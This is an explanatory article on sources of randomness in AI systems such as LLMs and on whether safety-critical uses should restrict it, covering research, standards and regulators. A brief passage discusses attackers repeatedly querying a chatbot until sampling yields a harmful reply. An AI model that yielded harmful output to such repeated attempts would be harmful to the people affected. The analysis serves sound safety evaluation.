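# Randomness in AI systems used where safety matters: whether to restrict it, how, and at what cost

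## Where the randomness in an AI system comes from

Many AI systems give different outputs when they receive the same input twice. Designers add some of this variation on purpose. The rest comes from how computers carry out the calculation and from changes that the user never sees. The variation is harmless when a chatbot suggests names for a cat, but it matters in safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can lead, directly or through other equipment, to death, injury or serious damage. Examples include reading a scan, steering a car and advising the operator of a power grid. Whoever decides how much variation to allow in such uses needs to know where it comes from, because a setting that removes one source leaves the others in place.

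Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and produce text piece by piece. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an LLM whether a patient may take two drugs together. The reply begins "No" and describes a risk of bleeding. A minute later the pharmacist sends the same words again, and the reply begins "Only" and describes a dose at which the combination is acceptable. Such differences are common, and the two runs (a run is one execution of a system on one input) could have diverged at several points.

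### The draw at each step

An LLM produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. Picking the token at random, weighted by the probabilities, is called sampling.

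The conversion follows a short formula:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

Dividing each result by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the name comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics. Suppose only three tokens have a serious chance of opening the pharmacist's reply: "No" with a score of 2, "Only" with 1 and "Yes" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Roughly one reply in eleven opens with "Yes". At T = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 the probabilities even out to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

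The order of the three tokens stays the same at every temperature. As T falls towards zero the likeliest token takes all the probability. The formula itself breaks down at exactly zero, so software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to take the likeliest token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. (Other settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw; a later section covers them.)

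Sampling is more likely to change something in a long reply than to change any single token. If a reply has 200 tokens and the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance that sampling picks the most likely token every time is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. After the first departure, every later token builds on different text. For example, a reply that has opened with "Only" must go on to supply a condition.

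Sampling is repeatable in principle. Software usually takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. On the *predictable outputs* page of Cohere's developer documentation, the example code prompts a model twice for a random word with the seed set to 45 and gets "onomatopoeia" both times. Users can repeat an output this way only if they have access to such controls, and they often know little about them. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports an experiment that sent 200 identical requests to each of several commercial models within about three minutes, leaving temperature and seed at the providers' defaults, which the experimenters had to record as unknown.

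### What remains at temperature zero

The pharmacist's LLM could have given different replies even if it had run at temperature zero. Anthropic warns its customers that this can happen. One cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). The graphics processors that run LLMs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on which other requests the server is handling. Differences between runs that arise this way are called numerical nondeterminism.

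Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". The model might give "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slightly different order of addition can swap the two figures, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" and the model continues the recipe from there. In the pharmacist's case, the scores of 2 and 1 are much too far apart for rounding to change which token is picked.

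In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, 50 times in each configuration, and measured how much the token probabilities varied. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Rounding changes all scores by similar amounts, but its effect on a probability depends on the probability itself. With two competing tokens, a probability p shifts by roughly p(1 − p) times the change in the gap between their scores, so a change of 0.04 shifts a probability of 0.5 by 0.01 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0004. Unlike temperature, this noise can change which token ranks first. Each model in the experiment ran on a single processor, which Fu and colleagues regard as the best case, so large commercial services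 may well vary more.

According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature zero is in the few items where two options are nearly tied, whereas sampling can change any answer the model is not certain of. Temperature zero therefore greatly reduces variation, but what remains is sometimes big enough to notice. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) gave eight tasks to five hosted LLMs configured to be deterministic and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs.

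The other sources lie outside the computation of a single reply, and temperature does not affect them. A provider may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. Customers can request a dated version instead, but only while the provider keeps it running. OpenAI lists a shutdown date of 1 April 2027 for the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025. An LLM that searches the web or opens a patient's record before answering will also receive different text if the web or the record has changed, even when the pharmacist types the same question. Users may not realise that this is happening. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity used in the lottery experiment, retrieves outside material by default.

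Training adds another kind of randomness. Developers start from random initial values and shuffle the training examples, so training the same design twice on the same data produces somewhat different models. A finished model's values are fixed, so this randomness can't explain why the pharmacist's two replies differed, unless the supplier retrained the model in between. If the supplier did retrain it, tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

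Learned controllers in robots and vehicles can also respond differently to the same input. Some compute a probability distribution over movements, such as an average steering angle and a spread around it, and draw one at random. A designer can remove this randomness by always using the average. Even then, the cameras and other sensors on a moving vehicle never deliver quite the same input twice, so their input, unlike a typed question, can be repeated exactly only in a laboratory.

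Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness that comes from sampling, and several recent models do not offer that setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature or the related settings, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores them. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model had rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepted only the default of 1. Returning an error is the better design for safety-critical systems, because a team whose setting is silently ignored may believe that it has switched sampling off.

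### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, correct

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and system state. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input and state. Joshi and colleagues point out that a server can be deterministic with respect to the whole batch of requests it processes together, while each customer, who sees only one of those requests, gets varying answers.

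Conventional software has the same difficulty. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) lists conditions that a program must meet for its behaviour in service to be deterministic. The hardware must have no intermittent faults. The system must keep no memory between uses, which rules out databases, and must not depend on a clock. The software must contain no race conditions, in which results depend on which of two processes finishes first. The paper attributes the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to race conditions. Few connected systems meet all these conditions. Someone on a mailing list for safety engineers asked Ladkin whether critical software on a multicore processor can and should be deterministic. Ladkin replied in *Deterministic or not?* (2024) that it can be, if the software is simple enough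 and the processor suitably configured, but that saying it should be probably goes beyond the current state of practice.

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do or when it will fail, and a deterministic system can still be unpredictable. A pseudo-random number generator, for example, repeats its sequence exactly when started from the same seed, yet programmers design it so that nobody can foresee the next number. Ladkin and colleagues add examples from chaos theory, including the biologist Robert May's formula, which turns each value x into the next value λx(1 − x). At λ = 4, a small gap between two starting values doubles, on average, at every step, so a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range within about twenty steps. If a program then tests whether x is below 0.5, it gives the same answer on every run from the same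 starting value, but that answer doesn't help people predict the result for a neighbouring one.

An LLM under greedy decoding can behave similarly when one word of the input changes. The model computes its scores from every token it has received, so any added word shifts all the scores. Suppose that, for the first word of its answer to the pharmacist's question, the model scores "No" at 2.0 and "Only" at 1.8. With "please" in front of the question, the scores become 1.9 and 2.0. Greedy decoding will always start with "No" for the first wording and "Only" for the second. The system is still deterministic, but adding "please" has changed the medical advice. A rule that small edits must have small effects would be too simple, because some single words should change the advice ("elderly" might be one).

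Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions and for a stated time or number of uses. In their note, Ladkin and colleagues argue that deterministic software has a probability of failure, contrary to a common view. A program may always succeed on certain inputs and always fail on others. Because inputs arrive with certain frequencies in service, the proportion of uses that end in failure is a probability, even though nothing in the program is random. If the program fails on 3 of 10,000 possible inputs and all are equally common, its probability of failure is 0.0003 per use. In a hospital where those 3 inputs are each ten times as common as any other, the same code has a probability of failure of about 0.003 per use, which is why the definition of reliability includes "under stated conditions".

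An output is correct if it meets the standard of the task, but whether it is safe depends on what happens next. A wrong dose harms nobody if the pump blocks it, and a correct dose may still cause harm if it arrives an hour late.

### Errors that recur and errors that come and go

The argument about frequencies extends to systems that sample. If q(i) is the share of uses in which input i occurs and f(i) is the proportion of runs on that input that fail, the probability of failure per use is the sum of q(i) × f(i) over all inputs. f(i) is always 0 or 1 in a deterministic system, but can be anything from 0 to 1 in a system that samples. A systematic error occurs on every run of the same input, so f(i) = 1, while other errors occur on only some runs.

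Two equally reliable systems can differ completely in how random their failures are. Suppose one fails every time on 3% of inputs, and the other fails 3% of the time on every input. If all inputs are equally common, each has a failure probability of 0.03. Repeating a request will eventually expose the second system's errors but never the first's, because the first returns the same wrong answer every time, which makes the answer look dependable.

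*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides evidence that much LLM error recurs across repeated runs. Thirty-eight models each answered sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems five times at temperature zero, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points. It hardly changed consistency, the degree to which repeated runs on the same input reach the same result, right or wrong. When the prompt asked for an explanation, accuracy fell from 0.622 to 0.491 while the consistency index fell only from 0.878 to 0.869, so an operator who checked only for disagreement between runs would have missed the drop in accuracy.

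An index of 0.87 corresponds to about two changes of answer in every three sets of five runs, so many errors still appeared in some runs but not others. Akimitsu reports that when models with a reasoning mode were wrong, their answers changed between runs, whereas models without one repeated the same wrong answers. The requests also went through a gateway to various providers, and some of their models may not have applied the temperature setting. The test added a whole passage, so it supports the point about a single word only by analogy.

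### Three levels of repeatability

People who ask for a repeatable LLM can mean quite different things. Joshi and colleagues set out three levels:

- Bitwise determinism: every run gives the same output down to the last bit. This requires greedy decoding or something equally fixed, arithmetic in a fixed order, and the same hardware, software and model throughout.
- Distributional reproducibility: single outputs may differ, but their frequencies hold steady. If 67% of replies to the pharmacist open with "No" this week, about 67% do so next week and on another server.
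- Semantic stability: the wording may vary, while the meaning or the outcome of the task stays the same, both when someone repeats the request and when someone alters it slightly.

Joshi and colleagues rank these standards from strictest to weakest, but the ranking is somewhat misleading. A system that opens a steady 9% of its replies with "Yes" meets the middle standard, yet it gives some patients the opposite advice from the rest. A system that returns identical bits for one wording can still reverse its answer when the pharmacist adds "please", which semantic stability would forbid. Joshi and colleagues argue against bitwise determinism as the default aim, for reasons discussed later.

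For many purposes, stable meaning is what matters. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) applies this standard to controlled business and technical processes, and considers whether runs differ in properties relevant to the process. Computer code is easy to check this way because one can run it. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero. They differed in variable names, layout and comments, but all of them were correct. An investigator reconstructing why a system gave a particular output before an accident would still want the identical bits, and an engineer who quotes a failure rate needs the distribution of outputs to stay the same as when someone measured it.

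## The case for restricting randomness, and the objections

People who want less randomness in safety-critical systems usually give one of four reasons: tests would be more informative, accidents would be easier to investigate, people would be treated equally, or small error rates would not accumulate over long tasks. There are serious objections to each. In several cases, the problem comes from errors, or from not knowing when they will occur, and would remain without the randomness.

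### A passed test and the next run

Engineers approve a system largely on the evidence of tests. If the system samples its output at random, it may respond differently the next time it gets the same input. One passed test is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in use, so a developer who wants tests to be reliable evidence should remove the variation. Suppose an LLM gives a dangerous answer to a certain question on 1 run in 100. A hospital that asks the question 500 times a year will almost certainly get that answer at least once, even though a tester who asked it only once would almost certainly have missed the error.

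Older safety-critical industries think along these lines. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. They report that engineers there treat variance as a liability even when average performance is acceptable, and that flight software and reactor protection have to respond deterministically. (The next section covers the rules themselves.)

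One objection to requiring determinism is that a test result carries over only to the identical input, and inputs in service rarely repeat exactly. Two pharmacists will word the same question differently, so the tester of a deterministic LLM still has to judge its behaviour on a huge range of inputs from a small sample. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the most critical conventional systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands (occasions on which the system must act). Tests alone cannot confirm a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Switching off sampling does not provide that understanding, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings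 are opaque.

The argument does hold when there are few possible inputs. If an alarm panel can send a model only 400 fixed messages, a tester can run all 400 once and know every answer, provided the model and the arithmetic stay the same. The argument also holds for regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to check whether it broke anything. Even Joshi and colleagues, who oppose determinism as a general aim, want to keep deterministic modes for regression tests and debugging.

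### Replaying an accident

To prevent a second accident, investigators need to find the cause of the first. They often do this by reproducing the failure and changing one condition at a time until it stops. If the system can behave differently under the same conditions, the failure may not recur when they try to reproduce it, so a system that can injure people should be repeatable.

Suppose an LLM has recommended a tenfold overdose, and repeating the same request produces that error 2% of the time. An investigator who repeats the request 30 times has a 55% chance of never seeing it. If the developer then rewrites the prompt, one run without the error is almost no evidence that the rewrite worked, because an ineffective rewrite would also give that result 98% of the time. The developer would need 149 error-free runs in a row before the chance of an ineffective rewrite producing them fell below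 5%.

However, an incident can be investigated without being reproduced. Air crash investigators, for example, work from flight recorders and wreckage. An operator can log the input, the material the model retrieved, the model version, the settings and the output. If investigators have access to the model, they can also feed it the recorded tokens one by one and recover each token's probability, to within small rounding differences. They would then learn which word introduced the overdose and how likely that word was. Repeated runs would add the 2% figure, which the hospital could use to estimate how many other patients to look for. Determinism does not guarantee a replay either, because the supplier may have retired the model.

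Accident investigation is therefore a strong reason to keep records and to keep old models available, but a weaker reason to forbid sampling in deployed systems. However, many customers of commercial LLMs cannot see the probabilities or the seed, so repeatable output may be their only way to replay a run. Records also don't remove the extra work that sampling creates for auditors. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits and change how a system can fail. Even if every run ended well, an auditor may have to approve several procedures where a deterministic system would have used one.

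### Treating like cases alike

If an LLM advises surgery for one patient and waiting for another with the same history and test results, the second patient has a complaint, even if doctors would accept either course. People who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same treatment, and sampling can treat them differently by chance. Anyone who accepts that principle has a reason to object to sampling wherever the output affects how a person fares. There is also a practical objection, since Rabanser and colleagues observe that users lose trust in a system that approves a request on one attempt and denies it on the next.

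The argument's weak point is the step from "alike in every relevant respect" to "identical input", because the notes on two real patients never contain exactly the same words. A deterministic LLM that changes its advice when someone adds "please" consistently treats like cases differently. Determinism can also make unfairness systematic. If a model's most likely output underrates pain when an interpreter has written the notes, greedy decoding repeats the mistake for every such patient, whereas sampling would spare some of them.

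Drawing lots can be fair, but only when people have equal claims to something scarce. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it, a draw gives each the same chance, while a fixed rule such as alphabetical order would keep favouring the same people. This argument doesn't justify randomness in choosing the dose of a common drug, because the right dose isn't scarce and patients gain nothing from an equal chance of getting the wrong one.

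The principle's requirement is closest to semantic stability. To check for it, testers have to reword requests and vary irrelevant details, as well as repeat requests unchanged.

### Small errors over many steps

The fourth argument concerns agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, for example by reading a record, ordering a test and writing up the result. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability 0.99, that errors are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task. A 20-step task then succeeds with probability 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82, and a 100-step task with probability 0.37. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time. An error rate that looks harmless in a single answer is thus unacceptable in a long task, and designers should remove the randomness from each step.

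The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the conclusion about randomness, because the 1% covers failures of every kind. A deterministic agent that fails on 1% of the inputs it meets at each step also completes 82% of its tasks, if its failures at different steps are unrelated. Turning off sampling helps only to the extent that unlucky draws caused the failures.

The overall success rate also depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. If the agent fails on the same 1% of tasks at every step, it completes the other 99%. In the worst case, each of the 20 steps fails on a different 1% of tasks, and the agent completes 80%. A 99% success rate per step can therefore mean an overall rate anywhere from 80% to 99%, and only tests of whole tasks can show where a particular agent falls. Agents can also recover from errors. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in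 ten would cut the failure rate per step to 0.1%, and 98% of 20-step tasks would then succeed. Intermittent errors are easier to repair because the agent can try the step again.

Sampling itself makes long tasks harder to test. With two possible choices at each of 20 steps, an agent can take more than a million paths (2^20 = 1,048,576), so at a late step it may be in a situation that no tester has seen. A deterministic agent takes a single path from the same starting point, as long as everything it interacts with also responds in the same way. That is a real advantage in a closed setting, such as a fixed sequence of operations on one machine, but it hardly exists on the open internet.

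### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Comparing two imaginary systems with the same average success rate is the easiest way to see how much randomness itself matters. Both attempt the same 100 cases. System A solves the same 90 on every run and always fails the other ten. System B solves each case on 90% of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which a system solves a case, the case scores (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average across cases. A scores 1, because always failing a case counts as just as consistent as always solving it. B scores 0.8², or 0.64.

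| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.64 |
| Cases solved on all of five runs | 90 | about 59 |
| Success if the majority of three runs decides | 90% | 97.2% |
| Success if the majority of five runs decides | 90% | 99.1% |

A's strength is that it fails on the same cases every time, so running each case once finds all ten. If those cases have something visible in common (for example, if all the patients are under two years old), the hospital can send such patients to a doctor and use A for everyone else without error. Otherwise, A's consistency is of little use, because about one in ten new patients will get a wrong answer and nobody will know which.

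B can fail on any patient, so the hospital has no group to exclude. Running B repeatedly and combining the outputs (discussed in a separate section) reduces these failures, as the last two rows show, because right answers from other runs usually outvote a wrong one. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that there is time to make them. A car with half a second to decide whether to brake may have time for only one run, and then a system like A, with known limits, is safer.

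Suppose someone makes B deterministic by always taking its most likely final answer. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 in every case, so B now gets all 100 cases right on every run. The same change can do harm in other systems. System C gets 90 cases right on 95% of runs and the other ten right on 45% of runs, and whenever it fails on one of those ten, it gives the same wrong answer. C also averages 90%. Always taking its most likely final answer makes C right every time on the 90 and wrong every time on the ten, as A is. Its average is still 90%, but the chance of a correct answer for patients in those ten cases falls from 45% to zero.

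Setting the temperature to zero makes a model use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step but doesn't always produce the most likely final answer. Suppose a reply about a dose begins with "Give" with a probability of 0.4, "Halve" with 0.3 and "Reduce" with 0.3. "Give" leads to the full dose, and the other two lead to half the dose. Half the dose is the more likely answer, at 0.6, but greedy decoding recommends the full dose every time.

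### A proposal to ban generative AI from safety-critical control

Cummings argues for the most drastic restriction in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. The paper calls on governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound, including LLMs) from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, or any other system that could directly or indirectly injure or kill people. The ban would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations (outputs that a model has wholly or partly made up) and developers have real-world testing facilities.

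Some of the evidence is out of date. Cummings cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for ChatGPT in legal analysis, and experiments in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. Much stronger models have since replaced these systems, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

The evidence from self-driving cars bears more directly on control. In March 2023, a self-driving Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section. Such missed objects account for about 10% of the self-driving crashes in US federal data. About twice as many crashes occur when a car falsely detects an object, brakes hard and is hit from behind. Cummings doubts that human supervisors could make up for such errors in a weapon. Operators who receive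 a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and then tend to accept whatever the machine recommends.

At first, the paper seems to target randomness. One chart places AI systems by how dangerous a failure would be and how nondeterministic they are, with generative AI in weapons at the extreme of both. The paper also states that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input, which is too sweeping. A trained image classifier usually has no sampling step, and small rounding differences seldom change its answer. The failure to recognise the rear of a bus may well be a systematic error rather than a random one.

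The condition for lifting the ban shows that its target is unpredictable error. Cummings believes that nobody can eliminate hallucinations but that researchers might learn to predict when they are likely. If shadows in tunnels caused false detections, for instance, brighter headlights might help. An LLM under greedy decoding would remain banned as long as nobody could tell when it would make something up. A system that sampled would meet the condition on hallucinations if people could predict its errors well enough. System A would stay banned at least until someone learned to recognise its ten bad cases in advance.

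Cummings concedes that a ban would slow innovation and also delay the discoveries that would make the technology safe, since developers learned how common false braking was only by putting cars on the road. To address this, the paper proposes physical test ranges, where systems can meet rare situations under controlled conditions, and a national research programme on hallucinations. It gives no figure for how accurate the predictions would have to be, so a regulator would have no test for when to end the ban.

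### The opposite position, and its experiments

Joshi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that an LLM computes a probability distribution over possible replies, and that fixing a single reply for each prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can go wrong. They describe several comparisons between one greedy answer and a set of sampled ones, mostly at a temperature of 0.7.

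The first comparison covers 17 models and four standard language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has an original version and three altered versions. The robustness ratio is the average accuracy on the altered versions divided by the accuracy on the original. Claude's ratios are between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 with a majority vote over ten samples. On one task, however, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, has a ratio 0.03 to 0.04 higher with greedy decoding than with the vote.

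In another comparison, the models are given a few examples and then classify reviews and online comments by sentiment and sarcasm. A vote over 16 samples beats greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models. The gain is smaller for the large LLaMA-3 70B, at about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. In a third comparison, models summarise news articles under instructions about length, content and style. Choosing the best of eight sampled summaries raises LLaMA-3's success rate from 0.48 to 0.64.

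The most striking numbers are in the reasoning and safety tables, and the captions describe both sets as simulated. In the reasoning table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill solves 67% of problems with greedy decoding and 82% when a problem counts as solved if any of 16 samples is right. In the safety table, the same model gives a harmful reply to 3% of malicious prompts with greedy decoding, and gives at least one harmful reply to 28% of them when sampled eight times.

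The results also warrant caution because one chart is labeled "Placeholder" and a caption contradicts itself. The caption puts the sampled robustness ratios of LLaMA-3 8B between 0.89 and 0.96, then gives 0.80 and 0.86 for two of the four tasks. The numbers are best read as illustrations of an argument until someone repeats the experiments.

Even taken at face value, these comparisons would not show that a deployed system should give varying answers. The first two compare one greedy answer with a vote that takes ten or 16 times as many runs. They are evidence against using a single greedy answer to get the best performance from a model, but a vote can be deterministic too. If the software draws its 16 samples from 16 fixed seeds, on arithmetic that repeats exactly, it returns the same majority answer every time.

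The reasoning comparison depends on someone who already knows the right answer and can pick it out. A model that solves a problem on only 10% of runs has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 runs. That helps a programmer who can run tests to find a working program, but not a pharmacist who receives 16 conflicting replies.

The safety argument rests on a formula that does not depend on the simulations. If a fraction q of replies to a prompt is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is about 15%. A tester who looks only at the greedy reply may miss the harmful ones, so greedy tests are a poor way to judge a system that will sample once deployed. But if the deployed system also uses greedy decoding, a user who types the same prompt gets the harmless reply the tester saw. The simulated figures of 3% and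 28% even support greedy deployment when an attacker could otherwise keep asking for new replies.

Joshi and colleagues answer that once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic model, it works every time. A slight rewording may also bring out a harmful reply that the original prompt did not. These are good reasons to test many wordings and many samples, and Joshi and colleagues make a strong case against judging a model by one run. Their case against deterministic deployment is much weaker, because their headline results compare greedy decoding with several samples. For a system that will give each user one reply, the relevant test would compare one greedy reply with one sampled reply on the same inputs.

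### When randomness protects

The arguments for and against restricting randomness change when someone wants the system to fail and can learn how it works. None of the examples so far has involved such a person.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. If the guard follows a fixed rule and an intruder knows it, the intruder always takes the other door and is never stopped. If the guard instead tosses a coin each night to choose a door, even an intruder who knows about the coin doesn't know that night's result, so they meet the guard half the time whichever door they choose.

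Equal chances are best only when a break-in would do equal damage through either door. Otherwise, the guard should still choose at random, but with probabilities calculated from the damage at each door. Suppose a break-in causes a loss of 3 through the first door and 1 through the second, and let p be the probability that the guard watches the first. The expected loss is 3(1 − p) if the intruder tries the first door and p if he tries the second, and he will choose the larger. The guard does best by making the two equal, which happens at p = 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.75 per attempt. The expected loss would be 1.5 if the guard tossed a coin, and 1 if he watched the first door every night.

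In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a larger version of this calculation to decide when and where to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. Their program, ARMOR, from the University of Southern California, models attackers who have watched earlier patrols, calculates how often to cover each place, and draws a random schedule with those frequencies. The police can keep every schedule, so the randomness doesn't prevent later investigation. The schedules need to be unpredictable only to attackers and only beforehand, but an intruder who obtained the random number generator's seed could foresee every patrol.

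The protection also depends on failed attempts being punished. An intruder who meets the guard goes to prison, but someone attacking a chatbot can just ask again. If 5% of replies to a malicious prompt are harmful, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of getting at least one. Sampling is therefore a weak defence for a chatbot unless the operator limits the number of attempts.

Randomised smoothing uses chance against a different attack, in which someone changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest label. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and one label wins with a probability p greater than one half. A mathematical result then guarantees that no change to the image smaller than

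σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winning label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. The software can only estimate p from a limited number of copies, so in practice the guarantee comes with a stated level of confidence.

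Smoothing uses random inputs to make the final label more stable, and using more noisy copies of the input also makes the label more repeatable. But the guarantee covers only small changes of the specified kind, and it applies to whichever label is most common among the copies. If the classifier reads most of the noisy copies of a stop sign as a speed limit, smoothing makes that wrong label just as stable.

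## What safety standards and regulators require

Official safety documents rarely restrict randomness itself. Most limit how often a system may fail, or require developers to establish what it will do before it enters service. A few restrict systems that keep learning while in use. Nuclear regulators come closest to demanding identical outputs. Aviation rules require airliners to carry a transmitter that works partly at random, although aviation also has a reputation for demanding identical outputs.

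The documents also differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope. An engineering standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Guidance is only advice, though a company that ignored it may have to explain why after an accident.

### Industrial control

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps or dam gates. The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

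The agencies' two reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can fabricate plausible but false information, which operators may then act on. The agencies mention randomness only when explaining what an LLM is. Citing an online tutorial on LLM settings, they say engineers usually build it in so that the same input does not always produce the same response. A plant that set the temperature to zero would therefore address neither concern.

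The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue Model, which groups a plant's equipment into levels by distance from the physical process. At level 0, sensors and other field devices supply data for training models. At level 1, some controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, where operators supervise a single process or production line, models check for early signs of faulty equipment. At level 3, which covers the whole site, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. LLMs typically appear only at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they may process data exported from the plant.

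The agencies describe established and potential uses without authorizing them. These uses include learned models running next to the machinery to keep equipment in a safe state, which is a safety task. The agencies object to systems that are too unreliable for the decision being made, and LLMs are their main example.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They say it is vital to know the states in which an AI system can fail and how its false alarms compare with its true ones. Suppose a model monitors 200 generators, two of which will break down within 30 days. If it catches both and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others, about ten of its twelve alarms are false. Operators who face mostly false alarms may stop responding to them, and this can happen even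 if the model is deterministic.

### Does aviation demand deterministic software?

*UAM Testing*, a web page by the aviation software firm AFuzion, repeats the common claim that determinism is fundamental to safety-critical systems and that the standards require proof of it. Its example is DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft. American and European regulators accept compliance with DO-178C as one way of meeting their legal requirements.

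No objective in DO-178C states that the same input must always give the same output. The standard sets objectives for how a team develops and checks software, with 71 for Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. Requirements must be accurate, unambiguous and verifiable. Code must trace back to them, testers must try abnormal inputs, and reviewers must consider the longest time a computation can take.

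The belief may come partly from the previous edition, DO-178B (1992), which allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools. Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can rely on its output without checking it. That rule covered tools such as compilers and test programs, not the software that runs on the aircraft. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A programmer could presumably then use an LLM with sampling switched on to draft code, as long as the verification really was independent.

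Aviation rules even require randomness in one case, the ADS-B transmitters that aircraft must carry in much of the world's busy airspace to broadcast their position. The technical standard requires airborne position messages at random intervals, spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. If two aircraft both transmitted exactly every half second, messages that overlapped once would keep overlapping, whereas random intervals soon separate them.

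The transmitter is acceptable because its designers specified the randomness and testers can check it. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reached a similar view of what matters in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, paid for but does not treat as policy. They defined a deterministic system as one whose future states involve no randomness, but noted that all physical systems contain some, such as noise in a sensor. The timing of a processor's operations can vary a great deal without harm if the whole computation finishes before its deadline. They found the term "deterministic" so complex that they stopped using it. Instead, they wrote that safety assurance rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation.

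Many people also use "deterministic" loosely. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes that the word sometimes refers to conventional software as opposed to machine learning, although a model that no longer learns may also be deterministic if it runs on suitable hardware.

### Fixed models and models that keep learning

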